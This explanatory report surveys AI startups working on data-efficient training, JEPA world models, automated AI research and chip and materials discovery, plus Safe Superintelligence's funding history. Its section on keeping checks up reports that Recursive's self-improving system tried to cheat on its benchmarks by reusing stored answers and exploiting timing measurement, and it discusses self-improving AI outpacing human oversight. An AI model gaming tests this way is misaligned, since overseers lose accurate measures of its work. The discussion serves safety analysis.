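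A tenfold saving within a few weeks is impressive, but reaching even the lower end of Flapping Airplanes' estimate would take a further 10,000-fold saving. Q Labs saves data by using far more computing power, arguing that computing power grows faster than the supply of data. Flapping Airplanes expects both to run short, so this approach would solve only the data shortage.

Academic researchers have also worked on this question through the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023. It limits entrants to about as much language as a child encounters and scores their models on a surprise test. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that borrowing from how children learn language and recombining the data in new ways have both helped. Adding images has been harder, which is a little surprising if children's other senses explain much of their advantage.

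For Flapping Airplanes, success would mean something like a model trained on 10 billion tokens that matches an ordinary one trained on 10 trillion, on tests that neither has seen. The count would have to include any text written by other models, since a small set of examples from a strong model contains much of what that model learned from a far larger dataset. The method would also have to keep its advantage as the data grows. If it cut the data needed by a factor of ten at 100 million tokens, five at 1 billion and two at 10 billion, it would probably be worth nothing to a frontier lab, though a robotics company with only a few thousand hours of recordings might still pay for it.

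## Why are some laboratories building world models?

Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agents in simulated worlds that people have to design. Several other laboratories are building world models, which are simulations that AI learns, mostly from video. They want robots to be able to test an action in the model before trying it in the real world. The best known of these laboratories are AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, and World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024 and the chip company AMD bought in 2026.

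Li and LeCun use the term "world model" differently. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Li's three categories: renderers, which draw worlds that look right; simulators, which reproduce a world's physical structure well enough to train robots in; and planners, which predict what a robot should do. LeCun defines a world model more narrowly, as one that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

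### Planning by comparing predictions

In LeCun's sense, a world model is a function f that takes the current state s and an action a, and predicts the next state:

predicted next state = f(s, a).

Suppose a robot has to push a cup along a table. The cup stands 20 cm from the left edge, the goal is at 50 cm, and the table ends at 60 cm. The robot's model predicts the result of three possible pushes:

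| Push | Predicted position | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 32 cm | 18 cm |
| Medium | 47 cm | 3 cm |
| Hard | 65 cm (on the floor) | 15 cm |

The robot chooses the medium push, checks where the cup stopped, and plans again from there. If it could only push gently or hard, comparing distances alone would lead it to choose the hard push and break the cup. The robot therefore needs a sensible way to score outcomes as well as an accurate model.

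To plan several steps ahead, the robot feeds each predicted state back into f. If it can choose among three pushes at each of ten steps, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences to compare. A small error in the first prediction can also grow with each later step.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

A real robot's camera supplies millions of pixels rather than a position in centimetres. LeCun thinks that predicting the pixels of the next frame, the obvious solution, wastes most of the effort on details that nobody could predict.

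In a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, 1,000 pixels might show leaves, each equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model predicting these pixels gets the lowest average squared error by guessing grey (0.5), which leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 250 in total, however long it trains. If the ball covers 20 pixels, learning exactly where it will go can reduce the error by at most 20. Modern video generators avoid the grey blur by drawing one plausible pattern of leaves, but drawing it still takes computing power.

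LeCun proposed an alternative in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, builds one from scratch. The training has four steps:

1. Hide part of an image or video. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y.
2. An encoder E, which is a neural network, turns each part into a list of numbers, its encoding.
3. A second network, the predictor P, guesses the encoding of y from the encoding of x.
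4. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two encodings, |P(E(x)) − E(y)|.

The model never has to redraw the leaves, so the encoder can omit them and keep the ball. To use such a model for planning, developers also train the predictor to accept an action as input. The planner then compares the predicted encodings with the encoding of a picture of the goal.

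### Representation collapse

The same freedom creates a serious problem, because an encoder that can lower the error by omitting the leaves can also lower it to zero by omitting everything. If E produces the numbers (3, 7) for every input, P can predict (3, 7) every time without error, even though the model has learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels avoids this problem because its targets come from the camera, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

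Meta's developers prevented collapse in their video model, V-JEPA 2, by computing the target with a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, and training never adjusts the copy directly to make its output easier to predict. This works in practice but doesn't guarantee against collapse, because an encoder that gave every video the same encoding would still score perfectly.

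A newer method, SIGReg, makes collapse expensive. It checks whether the encodings of many different inputs spread out evenly in every direction, in the shape of a bell curve, and adds a penalty if they don't. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the total that the training program minimises for a robot:

average of |P(E(o), a) − E(o′)|² + λR(E).

Here o is what the robot observes before action a, and o′ is what it observes afterwards. R is the SIGReg penalty, and λ is its weight. If every observation has the same encoding, the first term is zero but R is large.

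Neither method ensures that the encoder keeps the details that matter. Encodings can be well spread out and still omit a thin wire that the robot is about to snag on, and the planner can't use information the encoder has dropped.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta that LeCun co-wrote, probably reports the most detailed public test of the idea. The researchers trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for what the arm was meant to do.

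The team installed the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. To choose each movement, the program samples 800 candidates, predicts the encoding that would follow each one, and keeps the candidates whose predicted encodings are closest to that of a goal photograph. It samples again around the best candidates, repeats this ten times, then makes the movement and takes a new picture. The comparison model, Octo, had been trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

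| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but each figure comes from only 20 trials. An 80 per cent success rate over 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 56 and 94 per cent. The robot also did much better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though picking up a box includes grasping it. Chance or differences in the set-up could explain this.

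The robot also had a lot of help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it photographs of two intermediate stages, so they had already done the long-range planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The program took 16 seconds to choose each movement, or nearly five minutes for the 18 movements of a full pick-and-place.

Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. It took four minutes per movement, never completed a pick-and-place, and matched V-JEPA 2 only at grasping a box. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes V-JEPA 2 as roughly 15 times faster. But V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many candidates in each round, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. These results strongly support LeCun's argument that drawing every pixel is wasteful,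 at least for planning.

### AMI Labs

Meta paid for V-JEPA 2 and published its code, so AMI Labs has no exclusive claim to the best evidence for its approach. It does employ some of the people who worked on V-JEPA 2, including LeCun and Michael Rabbat, who are both authors on the paper. Rabbat leads the company's work on world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, or $4.53 billion after it. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product.

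Rabbat told a conference that AMI was still in a "research and building phase" by September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. AMI and its partners had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, co-founded the health AI company Nabla, so medicine is a natural place to start, but AMI has not named a product. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world-model companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy them or reach their markets first, but some may keep quiet because they haven't yet found a use for their research.

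The research is more visible, with two papers from LeCun's circle published in late May. Tech Times describes one as a formal proof about what a JEPA can learn, with guarantees that depend heavily on how developers train it. The other is a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle.

Two papers from October address weaknesses in V-JEPA 2. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner can start from sensible suggestions instead of random movements. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a hierarchy of world models. A hierarchy is usually meant to plan a long task in a few large steps and leave the details to a lower level. This might eventually replace the intermediate photographs. These papers improve the method, but they don't give AMI's investors a product to judge.

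### World Labs and interactive video

World Labs took the opposite approach and released products early, opening Marble to the public in November 2025. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a model that turns text, photographs, video or a rough layout into a three-dimensional scene, which users can edit and export to other software. One export format, the Gaussian splat, represents the scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. In January 2026 the company let developers generate scenes from their own programs. World Labs says Marble is intended for users such as game designers, visual effects artists and robotics engineers. ClawBeat's summary describes the examples more as demonstrations of what Marble can do than as products for a particular market.

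World Labs' next model, Atlas, generates images, video and 3D scenes. In an example from *Atlas* (2026), the model reproduced a garden correctly from one photograph but invented the buildings around it. It got the cottage right after a second photograph and the main house after a third. Such inventions do no harm in a film, but a robot that practises in a generated kitchen may learn to reach for a cupboard that isn't in the real one. More photographs reduce the problem, and World Labs says Atlas can use more than a hundred.

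A Marble scene barely qualifies as a world model under LeCun's definition. Users can move the camera through it, but the scene doesn't predict what will happen if they push a table. Developers can add a physics engine, and World Labs promotes Atlas for turning video of real places into robot simulations.

World Labs made Atlas generally available on 12 November 2026. AMD had agreed in September to buy the company, and *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (Evertiq, 2026) reported on 17 November that the $8.2 billion deal was complete. Li became AMD's chief scientist. World Labs (2026) said it agreed to the sale because it wanted to grow and to work more closely with the hardware. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) adds that the purchase helps AMD compete with Nvidia. World Labs is therefore no longer an independent neolab, but its investors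 now have a sale price for their stakes, whereas AMI's investors have only a valuation.

Interactive video models are closer to LeCun's definition, because they take an action as input. The player presses a key, and the model draws the next frame from the recent frames and the key press. Overworld, a small Rhode Island company, makes game worlds this way. Its founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctorate on language models. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced a much larger system, Genie 3, whose worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. World Labs showed a real-time version of Atlas in November 2026.

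These models are easy to demonstrate and fun to play with, but a convincing picture isn't necessarily a correct prediction. If a door moves to a different wall while a player is out of the room, the game is a little strange, but a robot that had planned its route through that door would be stuck. Li similarly doesn't trust renderers to teach robots much, though she considers them the most commercially useful world models today.

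### Can a language model learn the same things?

LeCun objects that language models learn from text, and he argues that they can't predict what their actions will do. Another of his arguments concerns the amount of data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

In raw quantity, the two are surprisingly close. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, that comes to

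16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, has also received 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes of data. Much of what the child sees is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as the child has been awake, yet it grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts. Watching is evidently not enough either, and a child also picks things up, drops them and feels their weight.

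LeCun's argument is strongest against models trained only on text, but the leading models of 2025 and 2026 also learn from images, and often from video. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025, adds robot movements to the outputs of a Gemini model and can fold paper. That year, DeepMind researchers found that Veo 3, a video generator, could solve simple mazes without training on that task. The strong version of the claim, that nothing built on a language model can learn to act in the physical world, therefore looks wrong, as does the idea that generating pixels teaches a model nothing about how the world works.

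The weaker claim that language models learn these things inefficiently has better support. Assran and colleagues tested how well models could predict what a cook would do one second later, allowing five guesses. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 per cent, while the best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6 per cent. Even a version of V-JEPA 2 with a 300-million-parameter encoder scored 32.7 per cent. The earlier system dates from 2024, and today's models are far stronger. However, Google researchers found in November 2026 that errors in visual perception still caused most of the mistakes leading models made on questions people find easy.

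The two kinds of model can also work together. When Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, the combination scored higher than any previous model of its size on several tests of questions about video. This suggests that a frontier lab could add LeCun's method to its existing language model, so the method could succeed without AMI Labs benefiting.

The robot results don't establish whether predicting encodings works better, because the models learned from different data. Octo was trained on over a million recorded robot movements, but not on the million hours of internet video used to train V-JEPA 2. That video may have helped V-JEPA 2 more than the decision to predict encodings did. Cosmos was trained on 20 million hours of video, so its poor results are stronger evidence, but its developers had not designed it for planning, and V-JEPA 2's own developers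 adapted it for the test.

To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would train three models on the same video and robot recordings, with the same computing power. One would predict encodings, one would predict pixels, and one would start from a language model. Each would get the same time to choose a movement and hundreds of trials with new objects in new rooms. Each model would also predict what would happen if the robot pushed a glass at the top instead of the bottom, and the researchers would then have the robot do both. LeCun's case would be much stronger if the encoding model needed only a tenth as many robot recordings to reach the same success rate. If the model that started from language did just as well, AMI Labs would have to explain what its customers gain from a separate kind of AI.

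## Which laboratories want AI to do the research?

AMI Labs, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes employ people to look for a better way to build AI. Five other neolabs want AI to do much of the research. Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil are automating AI research and engineering. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company, uses AI to design the chips that AI runs on. Periodic Labs wants AI to run physics and chemistry experiments. Discovery Loop plans to start with machine learning before moving to science and engineering in general.

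All five laboratories depend on a system that proposes a change, builds or runs it, measures the result, and uses it to choose the next change. They differ mainly in what they measure and how long they have to wait for results.

| Laboratory | What the AI proposes | What gives the feedback | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, Mirendil | Changes to a model or its training code | Test scores and running time | Large training runs |
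| Ricursive | Chip layouts | Design software, then the finished chip | Manufacturing |
| Periodic | Materials and recipes for making them | Laboratory instruments | Making and testing samples |
| Discovery Loop | Machine learning changes first, other experiments later | Any outcome it can measure | Depends on the field |

### Automating AI research

The best-known small example comes from outside the neolabs. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an experiment called autoresearch, in which an AI agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the edits that help. Each test takes five minutes on one chip, so the agent can try almost 100 ideas in eight hours. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agent was improving a much simpler model, not itself, and that the training program was only 630 lines long. Karpathy said he expects every frontier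 lab to do the same with its far larger programs and called the remaining work "just engineering".

Recursive wants to go much further. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, who founded the chatbot company You.com, and it came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million. Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, describes the goal as a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself to fix them without human involvement. The company's system works like this:

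1. It proposes an idea for improving a chosen score.
2. It writes the code and runs the experiment.
3. It repeats promising experiments to rule out luck, and checks whether the program cheated.
4. It records what it learned and picks the next experiment, sometimes combining changes from separate lines of work.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three public benchmarks.

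| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small model in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on AI chips | 0.699 out of 1 | 0.754 out of 1 |

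Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The previous best on that test came from a community of dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents, and it needed about 1.3 times as much training as Recursive's model to reach the same quality. Recursive's system also started from a plain, old-fashioned design that scored 1.059 and improved it to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive cautions that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the community's tricks, because the language models it uses may have been trained on text describing them.

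These are real improvements, and Recursive published material from the runs so that others can check them. But the speedrun gain is less than 3 per cent. Socher later made the gain sound larger than it is by saying, in a press release from Amazon (2026) about a $410 million cloud contract, that the system can "outperform years of human optimization". The system beat a record that people had spent two years improving, which is much easier than making two years of progress from scratch.

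Recursive chose these benchmarks partly because each gives a quick, clear score. Nobody knows how well the gains carry over to a frontier model, whose training run takes weeks. Prime Intellect, which builds open AI infrastructure, gave 18 models a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and let them work alone for up to eight days, in 153 runs. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company says it has no strong conviction that methods developed this way would scale or be useful in real training.

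Agents have done much worse when the task is to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human researchers' improvement. This was an early version of the test and covered a single technique, so a different paper might have given a better result. Still, inventing a technique is closer to Recursive's ultimate goal than cutting two seconds from a training run. Socher seems to accept the difference. The summary of a talk by Socher (2026), *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, distinguishes systems that truly improve themselves from short optimisation runs like NanoChat's.

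Mirendil leaves more of the work to people. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, who had worked on automating research at Anthropic, founded it with two others. It raised $200 million in June and another $1 billion in November. In October the company described how one researcher used AI agents to train a coding model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and the agents ran the experiments. The feedback therefore came from both test scores and the researcher's judgement.

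That is an impressive amount of work for one person, but it doesn't match what the company's investors have said. Explaining in *Mirendil* why Kleiner Perkins invested, Hamid (2026) wrote of models doing AI research: "Not assisting. Doing it." In Mirendil's example, the agents assisted a person who made the most important decisions.

### Designing chips

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini started Ricursive after leading a Google project now called AlphaChip. Its premise is that AI can design better chips, which can train better AI, which can design the next chips. TechCrunch put Ricursive's funding at $335 million in February 2026.

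The founders' 2021 paper in Nature, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, explains one part of the loop. A neural network places the large blocks of a chip on a grid, one at a time. Software then estimates how much wire the layout needs and where the wiring would be too crowded. The network learns which placements work through reinforcement learning, with these estimates as the reward. The network could produce a layout in under six hours, and Google used the method on its own AI chips.

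Other engineers have disputed how much the method adds. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found that older placement methods often did as well or better. The Google team replied that the group had skipped the pretraining and used far less computing power. The argument has lasted for years even though both sides can measure a layout with the same software. A numerical score doesn't always settle which method is better.

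Placement is also only one stage of chip design. Engineers have to check that the circuit works as intended, and a factory then needs months to make the first samples. The design software gives feedback in minutes or hours but only predicts how the chip will behave. AI research gets faster only after manufacturers have mass-produced the new chips and somebody has installed them, so one cycle of Ricursive's loop probably takes years.

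### Experiments in a real laboratory

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google. Fedus wants to use AI to accelerate science. "The main objective of A.I. is not to automate white-collar work," he said, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

In a loop for finding new materials, a model suggests a compound and a recipe. Robots weigh, mix and heat the powders, an instrument such as an X-ray machine examines the product, and the model uses the result to choose the next recipe. The feedback comes from physical experiments, which give the company data that competitors don't have.

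Cubuk's earlier work shows why the experiments matter. At Google, Cubuk worked on GNoME, an AI tool that predicted over 2 million new crystals in 2023. *Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers raise whopping $300M seed to automate science* says the tool "discovered" them, but it calculated only that they should be stable, and nobody had made most of them. Cubuk also co-wrote a 2023 paper about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The following year, Leeman and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, the software had often misread the X-ray patterns and mistaken known compounds for new ones. Errors like these would mislead an AI that uses the results to choose its next experiment.

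Physical experiments are also slow. The OECD reports that Adam, an earlier robot scientist that studied how yeast grows, started more than 100 new experiments and took over 10,000 measurements a day, but each experiment ran for many days. Running experiments in parallel produces more results, but the first result doesn't arrive any sooner. If each experiment takes five days and depends on the one before, ten of them take 50 days, however many robots the laboratory has.

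### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean's company, Discovery Loop, has the broadest plan. Its website describes the same cycle of proposing, running, examining and refining experiments, but with thousands running at once. It will automate machine learning research first and use the results to improve its own technology. Chip design, drugs and materials come later, according to Liu's (2026) account of Dean's first public appearance after leaving Google, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. The company believes the approach can solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. This excludes problems without a reliable measure of success, which are also the hardest for Ineffable.

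In the December announcement of the $1.2 billion seed round, Dean reported that the company had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents worked on its models and infrastructure. The company had also written its own systems for storing files, tracking changes to code and scheduling work on its chips. The Financial Times also reported the round, but according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* it cited Dean, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

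The company's 5,000 loops over its first 119 days average about 42 a day. The number is hard to interpret because a loop could be a five-minute test or a week's work, and Dean doesn't say how many produced a lasting improvement. If someone tried 5,000 useless changes and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking helpful by luck, about 250 would look like improvements. Results on a public benchmark, like Recursive's, would be more informative.

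Dean's co-founder Quoc Le said in an interview that today's models aren't very good at coming up with new ideas worth trying, Liu reports. People and AI will therefore propose ideas together at first, with more automation later. This fits what Owen and Bye found.

### How much faster could research get?

Some people expect recursive self-improvement to make progress faster and faster, because each AI would help build a better successor. Whether it does depends heavily on the work that AI can't speed up.

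Suppose a research project takes 40 weeks. The researchers spend 20 weeks writing code and analysing results, and 20 weeks waiting for experiments. AI makes the first half ten times faster, so it now takes 2 weeks, but the experiments still take 20. The project takes 22 weeks instead of 40:

40 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.8 times faster.

If AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 20 weeks, so it could never be more than twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

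1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with many processors in 1967.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The same limit affects a series of AI models that each help to build the next. Suppose the first takes 12 months to develop, and each model halves the development time of its successor. Ten models then take about 24 months, and the last few arrive within days of each other. But if 6 of the original 12 months are spent on experiments that AI can't speed up, and every later model needs the same experiments, ten models take about 72 months. That is much less than the 120 months they would take without AI help, but no model takes less than six months.

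The best argument against treating the limit as fixed is that AI can reduce the time experiments take by choosing better ones, running more at once, or making each one faster. If Recursive's 1.3-fold training speedup applied to all the experiments in the 40-week project, their 20 weeks would fall to about 15, and the project would be 2.3 times as fast as before instead of 1.8. But researchers often use the time saved to run larger experiments, which take just as long. Physical experiments are harder to shorten because researchers have to wait, for example, for yeast to grow.

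### What the large companies report

The large companies are trying to automate their research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

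Doubling in seven months is fast, but succeeding at 46 per cent of tasks doesn't mean the agents can do 46 per cent of research. Even if all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks, and the successful ones took no time, the researchers would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so by the formula above they would work at most 1.9 times faster. They also have to find out which tasks the agents got wrong.

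The independent evaluator METR found that AI was roughly doubling Anthropic's pace, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). If AI made the work it helps with ten times faster, it would have to help with about 56 per cent of all the work to double the pace. Way Into AI notes that most evidence on self-improvement still comes from the laboratories themselves, which makes an outside estimate especially useful.

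Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

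Less than two months later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. Both statements could be true if AI helped a great deal with particular improvements without changing the overall trend, or if the situation changed in November. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it included measurements. Its finding is also consistent with the 40-week example for a company limited mainly by computing power, since writing code faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

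### What can a small laboratory add?

Recursive and Mirendil are competing with companies that have stronger models, more chips and the same plan. Recursive's $410 million contract would pay for roughly 3,000 chips over three years at the rental prices in the last worked example on computing costs. OpenAI's plan with Nvidia was for ten gigawatts, enough for about five million chips. If experiments are the slowest step, the number of chips matters more than how clever the agents are.

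Chips may get cheaper to rent. The Information reported around the start of December that rental rates were falling, and the chief executive of the video company Luma AI called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

A small laboratory doesn't need to train the model that does the research. Discovery Loop says it will use frontier AI models, and outsiders have already done well this way. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system from PSI, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by its third day of work. But a neolab that uses another company's model depends on a company that wants to build the same thing and can test its newest model on its own research first.

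Mirendil plans to sell AI research tools. The large AI companies use their best research systems mainly on their own models, so universities, drug companies and manufacturers might pay for something similar. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes the pitch as selling self-improving AI research to everyone. In November, Mirendil's agent platform, Lor, was still in an invitation-only trial, and access to another product, Fern, was "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). The plan makes sense, but OpenAI or Anthropic could offer a similar tool at any time.

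Ricursive and Periodic are probably in a stronger position. Chip designers may not want to share their plans with Google, and a rival with a better language model would still lack Periodic's laboratory and the data from it. Both companies' loops are slower, so they are unlikely to produce the sudden progress that Recursive hopes for, but they are harder to copy.

### Can the checks keep up?

The main safety worry is that a system could improve itself faster than people can test it. People might understand each new version a little less well than the last, and a flaw in one version could pass to later ones. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, says experts disagreed about automated research. Some thought it might rapidly speed up AI progress and leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others saw it as an ordinary extension of the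 software tools that researchers already use. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is between these, with AI speeding up the work while people stay in control of the research.

Recursive's experiments already contain a mild version of the problem. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that the system tried to cheat on all three benchmarks. On SOL-ExecBench, for example, some programs stored and reused earlier answers, or exploited how the test measured time. A system that improves itself by keeping whatever scores well would also keep undetected cheats and build on them.

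Recursive responds by making checking part of the loop. It applies stricter automatic tests as the system gets better at searching, and updates them with help from people and AI. The company says its AI runs experiments on how to "safely improve itself". *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, one of the company's main investors, cites its commitment to safety and "rainbow teaming", a technique Rocktäschel helped to develop. Rainbow teaming uses one model to generate many different attacks on another, so that developers can find and fix the second model's weaknesses.

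These are sensible precautions, and Recursive deserves credit for publishing the cheating attempts. The precautions work best when a program's output is simply right or wrong. It is much harder to test automatically whether a new model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. Using AI to update the tests helps only if that AI doesn't share the blind spots of the system it is checking.

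Discovery Loop has published less about safety. The company says on its website that it wants AI to be "a deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", and it is a public benefit corporation, but Dean's funding announcement doesn't mention safety. For now, people at the company propose ideas alongside the AI, which gives them a chance to notice when something goes wrong. Kumar notes that full recursive self-improvement would remove that step.

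Both companies could answer the worry more convincingly by testing their checking systems. Researchers would plant cheats and hidden flaws of kinds the system had never seen, publish the share it caught, and repeat the test with each new version of the AI. If that share fell as the AI improved, the company would know it had to slow down.

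## What has Safe Superintelligence Inc. done so far?

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), Ilya Sutskever's company, has raised about $8 billion but had released no model, product or paper by mid-November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Almost everything the public knows about SSI comes from a few short announcements, one long interview and a lot of rumour. Recursive and Discovery Loop have disclosed more about their experiments.

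### One goal and one product

Sutskever announced the company in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The other founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They set up offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. On its website, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said it would improve its AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

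The founders wanted their safety work to be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", as Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reported. Sutskever also ruled out selling anything before the company built superintelligence. He used "safe" to mean something like nuclear safety, rather than the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*.

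In September 2024 the company raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and DST Global. Another investor, NFDG, was an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. SSI had ten employees, according to The Hindu's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new safety-focused AI startup SSI raises $1 billion*, so it raised $100 million per employee, compared with $28 million at Discovery Loop. SSI didn't disclose its valuation, but sources told Reuters it was $5 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Co-Founder's Safe Superintelligence Raises $1 Billion Amid AI Funding Frenzy*.

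By April 2025 SSI had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. If both valuations include the new money, the older shares had become six times as valuable in about seven months:

($32 billion − $2 billion) ÷ $5 billion = 6.

SSI had published no research in those months that could explain the increase.

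### Gross leaves for Meta

Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross left on 29 June 2025 and joined Meta's new superintelligence division. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do," Sutskever wrote to staff and investors, in a message reproduced in SSI's *Updates* (2025).

That November, in an interview published as *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a co-founder would leave if SSI were making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta's offer had let Gross turn a stake into cash quickly, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. That is a fair answer. The technical team already reported to Sutskever, so Gross's departure is weaker evidence about the research than the loss of several senior researchers would be.

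The company has stayed small. LinkedIn listed 33 employees in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the number at more than 50. The higher figure is probably closer, because LinkedIn counts only people who list their employer, and some employees of such a secretive company may prefer not to.

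### The Nvidia deal

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia made what both companies called a "substantial" investment, and SSI got access to Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia hardware that Thinking Machines had agreed to use in March. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future systems. The announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) says the deal will increase SSI's compute about tenfold but gives no deadline. SSI promised the increase within 12 months in a post on X, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

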